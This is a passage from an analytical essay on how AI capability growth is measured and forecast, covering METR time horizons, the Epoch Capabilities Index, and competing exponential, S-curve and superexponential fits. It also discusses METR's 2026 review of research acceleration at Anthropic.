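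Most of the gain came from models released around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same estimates, so the finding changes the middle of the chart much more than its recent end. The best horizon nearly doubled twice when it rose from 4 to 15 minutes, but the models' chances of success improved little at any task length.

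Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability, α, without converting it to minutes. They expected no particular resemblance to METR's chart. After they stretched and shifted the α scale to fit, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did.

METR's line may therefore track ability more accurately than task length. The points rise in the right pattern, but in the flat stretch the task lengths on the axis can be wrong. So the finding doesn't undermine the exponential growth of the published estimates.

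Their analysis doesn't answer Witkin, because they assumed that the tasks represent real software work and that METR measured human time well. They examined only how human time relates to difficulty for AI, and they warn that this relationship could change again for longer tasks. If difficulty again rose little between week-long and month-long tasks, AI models could progress from one to the other quickly without becoming much more capable, whereas if it rose steeply, they might progress slowly even while improving a great deal.

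### Where the scale runs out

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by drawing new random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range compared with a fourfold one for GPT-5. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit.

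In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says the model reached the upper edge of METR's range. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, less than one doubling above 16, so METR had almost no way to tell a 16-hour horizon from a much longer one. The result is good evidence that the model could do most of METR's tasks, but not of how fast horizons had been growing that spring.

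Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. A random sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. A company that announces such a lead has no good evidence that its model is better.

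Longer tasks would allow longer horizons to be measured, but timing people on them takes many hours. Four people attempting a 40-hour task would need up to 160 hours. Thirty such tasks would take up to 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and some attempts would fail. Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could create enough hard software tasks to measure horizons through the end of 2026. AI agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months.

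It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no feedback. METR can't tell from its data, because none of its tasks have a model going back and forth with a human. Most projects that last for months also need several people, and METR designs its tasks for one person working alone.

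### The update of November 2026

METR published its new measurements on 20 November 2026. In the title, Kinniment and colleagues call the relevant capabilities both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended.

The longer tasks let METR extend the chart past the old ceiling, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially on work that a program can check. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the doubts about the untimed long tasks in the old suite also apply to the new part of the scale. That part determines how fast the latest models appear to be improving.

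The open-ended tasks address Witkin's criticism more directly. METR chose work that matters for automating AI research and requires judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did worse than people.

The models had nevertheless improved at designing tests. A year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar", and it now rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar and still be of no use to its researchers. Either way, a model that could complete very long programming tasks was only beginning to do acceptable work on test design, which is part of the job of METR's staff.

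Reinforcement learning probably explains some of this gap. A model can practise coding millions of times because a program can check within minutes whether the code works. Judging whether a new test of AI is worth running, or a research direction worth pursuing, takes much longer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on them.

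These results don't show that judgment is improving more slowly than programming. Ratings such as "borderline above the bar" have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them to compare with the one for software. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

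## How the choice of scale, data points and trend line changes the picture

Two people can plot the same AI models correctly and get very different pictures. Progress since 2024 looks like a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but measured in hours of human work, it curves steeply upward. The picture, and any forecast that extends the trend line, also depends on which models people include and where they start the line.

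### The same progress in points and in hours

Suppose the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI. If the index rises by 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured, the time horizon doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase. Starting from one hour, it would reach 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three, while the index would rise by the same 15 points each year.

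The conversion rate is only a rough guide because it depends on the year METR's trend starts. Dividing Epoch AI's 14 points by the number of doublings a year in METR's 50% trends gives 5 points per doubling if the trend starts in 2023, and 3.4 if it starts in 2024. At 3.4 points per doubling, a gain of 15 points a year would mean task length growing 21-fold a year.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, makes this kind of conversion with a real model. It turns the model's jump in index score into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon, from 12 hours to 87 in two months, and calls this "completely insane". But the 12-hour figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so even a perfect conversion would give anything from 36 to about 480 hours. METR's tasks could not confirm any figure in that range, because its measurements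 were unreliable above 16 hours.

The same test runs can show exponential growth when the chart plots models' time horizons and a straight line when it plots the share of tasks they complete. METR's tasks range from a couple of seconds to about 30 hours, or roughly 16 doublings. If METR had spread its tasks evenly across those doublings, each doubling of a model's time horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks it completes. If time horizons doubled at a steady pace, that share would rise in a straight line.

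### Does capability have a natural unit?

Neither picture is wrong. Arguably, AI has no single true rate of improvement, because general capability has no natural unit.

Epoch AI calculates its index with a formula much like METR's:

log(s/(1−s)) = a × (C − D)

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference between C and D matters, so Epoch AI could add 100 to every C and D without changing any predicted score. It could also double every C and D and halve every a. The zero and the size of a point are therefore conventions. Epoch AI originally rated GPT-5's capability at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. Calling a model with 150 points 20% more capable than one with 125 would be meaningless.

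The formula also determines which gaps count as equal. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different formula might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

Two hours are twice as long as one, but someone who can do tasks that take twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, because the time a person needs rises steeply with the difficulty of the task. A bookkeeper might need five minutes to check a petty cash tin and 50 hours to untangle the accounts of a bankrupt firm, but a trainee who progresses from the first job to the second hasn't become 600 times better at bookkeeping.

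Treating hours as a measure of capability also gives odd results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress AI researchers had made up to Opus 4.5.

Someone who prefers to measure in hours can reply that most people don't need a unit of general capability. They want to know when AI could do a job that takes a person a week, and a week of work means something to them in a way that 15 index points don't. Employers also pay for work by the hour. This is a good reply for claims about the length of tasks, but it doesn't justify going from "tasks twice as long" to "twice as capable".

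### "5000 times more capable than GPT-4"

O'Neill and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will have about 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5. They base this on the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success, which they expect to keep doubling about every seven months.

The arithmetic is sound. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take 86 months at that pace, or until May 2030 counting from GPT-4's release. But METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4's 50% time horizon as 3.5 minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. The 80% horizons are shorter, so using them would give shorter tasks.

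An AI model that could complete software projects of that length would be extremely useful. But a builder who goes from hanging shelves in four minutes to renovating houses in eight weeks is doing jobs almost 5,000 times as long, and few clients would call her 5,000 times as capable. At five index points per doubling of task length, the same forecast would appear as a rise of about 61 points on the ECI.

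The claim may even understate the growth in task length. GPT-5's time horizon was already 61 times GPT-4's, so reaching 5,000 times GPT-4's would take another 6.4 doublings. Counting from GPT-5's release, that would happen by January 2029 on the slowest of METR's trend lines and by February 2027 on the fastest.

### Where the trend line starts

The only difference between those two trend lines is the date from which METR includes models. This table extends each of METR's three trends from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6:

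| Models released since | Doubling time | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 574 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 3,627 hours |

The forecasts range from about one to five working weeks after one year, and from four weeks to nearly two working years after two years.

There are good reasons to start the trend line later. The models of 2019 could complete only tasks that take people a few seconds, and they may reveal little about models that write whole programs. Around 2024, developers also began to train models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace by fitting several curves to four measures of progress and comparing how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures,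 which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

The speed-up on both the ECI and METR's chart may be partly a product of the tests, so the two charts may not confirm it independently. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. METR's longer tasks also rely on these skills more than its single-step tasks do. If such tests separate models more sharply, the same real improvement produces a bigger rise on both charts.

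Even a real change of pace may not last. Some of the speed-up may have come from giving post-training a larger share of the computing power, and a share that started at about 1% would pass 50% with its sixth doubling, after which it could not double again. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) thinks the share going to reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again.

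Progress comes in uneven steps, so any long series has stretches that are steeper than average. Someone who chooses the start date after seeing the data can begin the line at one of these stretches and find a fast trend even if nothing lasting has changed. A later start also leaves fewer models, so each one has more influence on the slope. In the extreme case, a line through only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of about 104 days. Moving Opus 4.6 to either end of its interval changes that to 43 days or slightly more than a year.

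METR partly avoids this problem by publishing all three trends. A speaker who shows only one trend should have a reason for choosing its start date that doesn't depend on the slope, such as the introduction of a new training method.

Combining companies with different growth rates can also bend a trend line. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows the total revenue of leading AI companies on a log chart. The line looks close to straight, but annual growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

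When two companies grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises each year. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

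### METR's report on Anthropic

The choice of scale, models and start date mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

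"Twice as fast" on an index means a line twice as steep, but restating the finding in hours makes both the speed-up and its uncertainty look much larger. METR's recent trend line rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, which implies roughly 15 a year before. If five points on this index also correspond to one doubling of task length, yearly growth in task length rose from eightfold to about 52-fold, and METR's interval for the recent rate runs from 23-fold to about 340-fold. That conversion is untested at such a pace.

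The 1.9 figure also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times as fast. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team disagreed on some points.

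Some of the models on the chart were unreleased. METR knew three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express says their training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own estimate was higher because it included newer models. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the interval. Including unreleased models makes sense for measuring how fast a company is progressing, because a company can finish a model and hold it back, but outsiders can't test those models.

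They can't check much of the other evidence either. METR writes that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

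The redactions matter most for working out what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Infobae also reports informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

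Wording can change the picture as much as a trend line. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

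### The alarm that followed

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post from the forecasting community, treats the report as evidence that time is running out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help. Its author writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away and that such rapid development would probably kill everyone. He also acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

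The 1.9-fold speed-up can't be used to predict that date. Extending the line gives a future index score, but no score marks the point at which AI can do research without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

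Some of the surprise was justified. According to the same post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, below METR's interval. Cotra, also quoted there, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, while finding it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

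Other reactions had less to do with the data. *uncutnews.ch's Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries part of METR's report in German with an introduction by an editor, Patrick Wood. He points out that the report uses the word "acceleration" 153 times, a count that does not measure growth, and shortens the doubling time of his personal "AI capability multiplier" from 3.1 months to 3.0, which raises his yearly growth factor from about 15 to 16.

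### One chart redrawn several ways

dprkay was concerned that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several versions. The first had no trend lines, which left readers to judge for themselves whether the points bend. With error bars as large as these, dprkay warns, the apparent speed-up could even be noise that happens to fit what people already expected.

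Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one underlying model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress on METR's recent trend. If dprkay is right, these data points add less information than two separate models would.

Another version of the chart showed only public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that these models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace. Its author thinks the internal models rule this out, so the case for a lasting speed-up rests heavily on data points that outsiders can't check.

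dprkay also followed Anthropic's largest models, first Opus and then Mythos. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before matched those points quite well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to allow researchers time to make use of Mythos, raised the figure to 1.69.

These readings describe the past year in similar ways but give different forecasts. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year and five points go with one doubling, the next year would bring:

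| Reading of the past year | Rise in index | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| A jump, then the old pace | 15 points | 8-fold |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 24 points | 30-fold |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old pace | 29 points | 52-fold |

dprkay's trend line rises fastest when it includes only Opus models, at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two rates can't both continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos, the larger model. Anthropic may have been using Mythos to train Opus, which would let Opus catch up quickly for a while. dprkay considers this only part of the explanation, but it is a good reason not to extend the Opus line far.

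After trying all these versions, dprkay thinks METR is right that progress is now about twice as fast, but thinks it was nearer 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. It is harder to judge how much of this is due to AI. Anthropic may also have been hiring quickly, and two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a factor. Another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

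## Whether the data show an exponential, an S-curve or something faster

METR's trend lines are all exponential and differ only in how fast task length grows. Task length could instead level off or grow faster than exponentially. People have fitted both kinds of curve to METR's data, and their forecasts range from a plateau in 2026 to infinite task lengths in the same year.

### An S-curve before it bends

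The most common S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y is half of L. The curve rises at the rate

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is approximately dy/dt = ky, which describes exponential growth. The logistic always lies below the exponential that matches its early growth, and the gap is exactly y/L of the exponential's value. When y is one sixteenth of the ceiling L, the gap is about 6%.

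Suppose that time horizons have a ceiling of 64 hours and the best model has reached 4. The matching exponential would be at 4 hours and 16 minutes. The two curves would then continue like this:

| Doubling times from now | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 1 | 7.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 2 | 13.5 hours | 17.1 hours |
| 3 | 22.3 hours | 34.1 hours |
| 4 | 33.0 hours | 68.3 hours |
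| 6 | 51.9 hours | 273 hours |

The logistic reaches its inflection point after 3.9 doubling times, or 19 months at 148 days each. Until then, it would be hard to tell the curves apart from a single estimate. In his note for METR, Kwa puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and the logistic doesn't fall to half the exponential's value until the inflection point. In March, METR (2026) made a correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, three times the gap at the start of the table. Using many models reduces the random error, but the slope of an exponential fitted to all of them would also change slightly, which would hide part of the gap.

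Better measurements might not help either. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually slow growth. They describe S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so even unlimited error-free measurements taken before that point would reveal nothing about the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar problem with the ordinary logistic curve, where data that stop partway up are consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings.

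People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth also tend to place the inflection point too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the curves kept placing it close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted Covid infections would peak that October, with a worldwide total of 14 million. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high.

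Early data can still rule out low ceilings. Once a model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the ceiling can't be five.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, each among the best when it was released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

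That date depends on how they measured the fit. They chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in minutes, while METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons. When error is measured in minutes, missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 10% adds 190 to the total squared error, while doubling GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. On a log scale, the GPT-4 error counts about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

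A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, and only three of the 15 came out after the supposed inflection point. The fit also gives little weight to the acceleration around 2024, which a logistic curve can't reproduce because its percentage growth always falls.

The logistic typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 (mean squared errors of 27 and 340). Ge and colleagues admit this comparison isn't fair, because METR's method doesn't minimize errors in minutes. They also tested the logistic on the same data they had fitted it to, so the result doesn't show that it would predict the performance of new models better.

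Their second model explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It divides a language model's ability into a base part and a reasoning part:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, with weights set by γ₁ and γ₂. Reasoning counts as zero for models without it. On this account, progress in base models was slowing when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and improvements in reasoning then kept the total rising. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered logistic curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last inflection point. Continued exponential growth would need further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning.

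The fitted model puts the inflection point, after which growth slows, in November 2024 for base ability and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Both dates come from the same data.

Another result suggests that the errors in minutes mean little. Ge and colleagues tried a version in which both parts grow exponentially. With the reasoning part set close to zero, that version could reproduce METR's simple exponential, so it should fit at least as well. But its mean squared error was more than eight times as large, because they had fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the time horizons in minutes.

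### What the next models did

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. He puts the Wharton paper first because the next model released landed above the paper's curve.

The paper's figures imply a rough upper limit for that curve. Its mean squared error is 27 over 15 models, so it can't pass more than about 20 minutes above GPT-5's 138 minutes. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so the ceiling can be at most about 5.3 hours. METR's newer task suite raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 8.2 hours.

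According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October 2026 gave 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR published the Opus 4.6 figure eleven days after the date on the Wharton paper. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is still below the ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview later reached the top of METR's range at 16 hours. The paper also left out Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published an estimate of nearly five hours for it in December.

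These results are strong evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but they don't rule out a ceiling of several hundred hours. They also don't settle whether the two-part model is right, because its forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026. METR's November 2026 update, which found some capabilities still growing exponentially, is the first real evidence against the two-part model, though the lengths of the new tasks are only estimates.

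Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. They did show that fragility, but their position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is more confident than the data justify. Its title, originally a question, now states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, and its abstract still says the inflection point passed in June 2025.

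### Did growth speed up?

Epoch AI's study of acceleration tested its curves more strictly. For each of its four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the models released up to a certain date and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

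Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work companies have recently trained models to do. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a speed-up.

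The three measures that did speed up mostly cover mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Two straight lines on a log scale describe a single change of pace, after which METR's measure grows exponentially again at a faster rate. Several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well. The study is therefore good evidence that growth sped up around 2024, but not that it is still speeding up. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so Epoch AI didn't test whether reasoning models are on their own S-curve. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both credit reasoning for much of the recent progress, but how long its effect will last remains an open question between them.

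*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, did include a curve that levels off. It compared four ways in which models' ability might change over time and found that all four fitted METR's newer data about equally well. These are the average dates at which each would reach a 50% chance of success:

| Path of ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
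|---|---|---|
| Straight line (task length grows exponentially) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A reader objected in the comments that METR has data going back to 2019, which the stranger curves would probably fit badly. The analyst added the older AI models, and the four scores still hardly differed. The power-law curve could have bent up or down, and it bent upward, which is some evidence against a gradual slowdown so far.

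METR's methods can also create or hide a bend in the trend. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for newer models rose, so the line became steeper. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can make steady improvement look like a burst of progress.

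### Curves with a date of infinity

A hyperbola grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date. Soon after GPT-5 came out, someone fitted this one to METR's time horizons:

H = C / (t_s − t)^q

Here H is the time horizon and t_s is the date at which it becomes infinite. A higher q gives a later date: November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. The hyperbolas seemed to fit much better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 for q = 2, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

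But the analyst had fitted the hyperbolas to the raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the raw scale, which gave the hyperbolas an unfair advantage. When another reader refitted the exponential to the raw values, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When both were fitted to logarithms, the exponential fit much better. The analyst accepted the correction. The first two predicted dates have since passed without an infinite time horizon.

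A comparison of how well two curves fit is fair only if both are fitted on the same scale. Ge and colleagues' comparison with METR used different scales, which favoured an S-curve, though they disclosed this.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a date of infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for AI that helps to improve AI:

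dA/dt = k × A^r

Suppose a measure of ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^r. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is even slightly higher, A becomes infinite on a fixed date. Not all superexponential growth ends that way. If the rate is proportional to A × log A instead, growth is double exponential, the kind Harris and Raskin described, and A remains finite at every date.

Ord also shows that infinite growth by a fixed date requires the time between one AI system and its successor to shrink towards zero. If each new system takes at least three months to build, there can be at most four generations a year, and ability stays finite no matter how much each one improves. Training runs and experiments take time, so he expects superexponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the time between systems any further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also predicts that practical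 limits will turn a hyperbola into an S-curve, well before the date when the hyperbola would reach infinity.

### Why time horizons might become superexponential

The best argument for superexponential growth in time horizons comes from how they are defined. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that an AI that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate, because no task would be too long for it. If developers ever build such a system, time horizons must rise from a finite number to infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth can't do.

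A model could have an infinite time horizon without infinite ability. In METR's formula, the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), where β is how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If a model had better than even odds on short tasks and did equally well on long ones, β would be zero and its time horizon would be infinite, even with a finite α.

The argument is sound, but it depends on someone building such an AI, and it doesn't establish when the curve will start to bend. That could happen when time horizons reach a week or only when they reach several years.

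Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is right. Suppose the next doubling takes 148 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together would then take 1,480 days, so a time horizon starting from GPT-5's in August 2025 would become infinite in August 2029. If each doubling takes 5% less time, that would happen in September 2033, and if they all take equally long, it would never happen. Yet the first three doublings would take 401, 422 or 444 days respectively, and METR's estimates are far too imprecise to detect a difference of six weeks.

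Kwa accepts the argument for eventual superexponential growth but warns that there is little data on its exact form. He says that one setting in a model from AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI milestones, can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The setting controls how the difficulty of each successive doubling changes, and either date depends mostly on it rather than on METR's data.

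### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander agrees that exponential growth must eventually slow, but he objects to people who use this fact to dismiss a forecast without giving a reason why growth should slow soon. He thinks they should present their model of what drives AI progress or, if they don't have one, fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it already has.

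The rule follows from assuming that we are seeing the trend at a random point in its life. We are then as likely to be in the first half as in the second. For a trend that has lasted a years,

chance of lasting at least r more years = a / (a + r)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and there is an even chance that it lasts another seven. (He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite.)

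The answer depends on which trend he means. Epoch AI found that the pace increased in 2024, so the faster trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and the same formula gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years. If METR's trend since 2019 continues from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in four years, and the formula gives the trend a 64% chance of lasting that long. On the trend since 2024, they would get there in 1.8 years, with a 53% chance that the trend lasts until then. The trend could also end because growth speeds up, as it did in 2024.

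We are also probably not looking at a random moment. Most people began to ask how long AI progress would last only once it was fast enough to worry them. If they tend to notice trends late, the formula will overestimate how long those trends last.

The weakest assumption behind the Lindy's law forecast is that we know nothing about what causes the growth. The forecast would still be seven years if every chip factory closed tomorrow. An epidemic becomes more likely to slow the longer it lasts, because it runs out of people to infect, and AI training also depends on a limited resource, money. If costs kept growing at the recent rate, the largest training run would cost about $3.2 trillion seven years after Grok 4. Either that growth slows or something else has to replace it.

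Alexander doesn't dispute this. He says the best way to predict a trend is to understand its causes, and he lists what forecasters do and don't know about AI. They know how data centres work and what they cost, and those who study the subject expect companies to keep expanding them at the present rate for another few years. Forecasters know less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, and nobody fully understands why adding computing power works so well. His choice between a full model and Lindy's law leaves out most people, who know some of the causes. They can be fairly confident about the next two years of computing power and much less confident about the five after that.

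*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025 doesn't fit a slowdown in 2026, but it covers only one company.

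In its original paper in March 2025, METR expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat. It thought training models to carry out long sequences of actions would probably speed growth up, though part of that might be a one-time gain. It also expected that once time horizons reached tens of hours, AI would do a substantial share of AI research, which would speed up further growth. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit that last prediction.

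## How earlier extrapolations turned out

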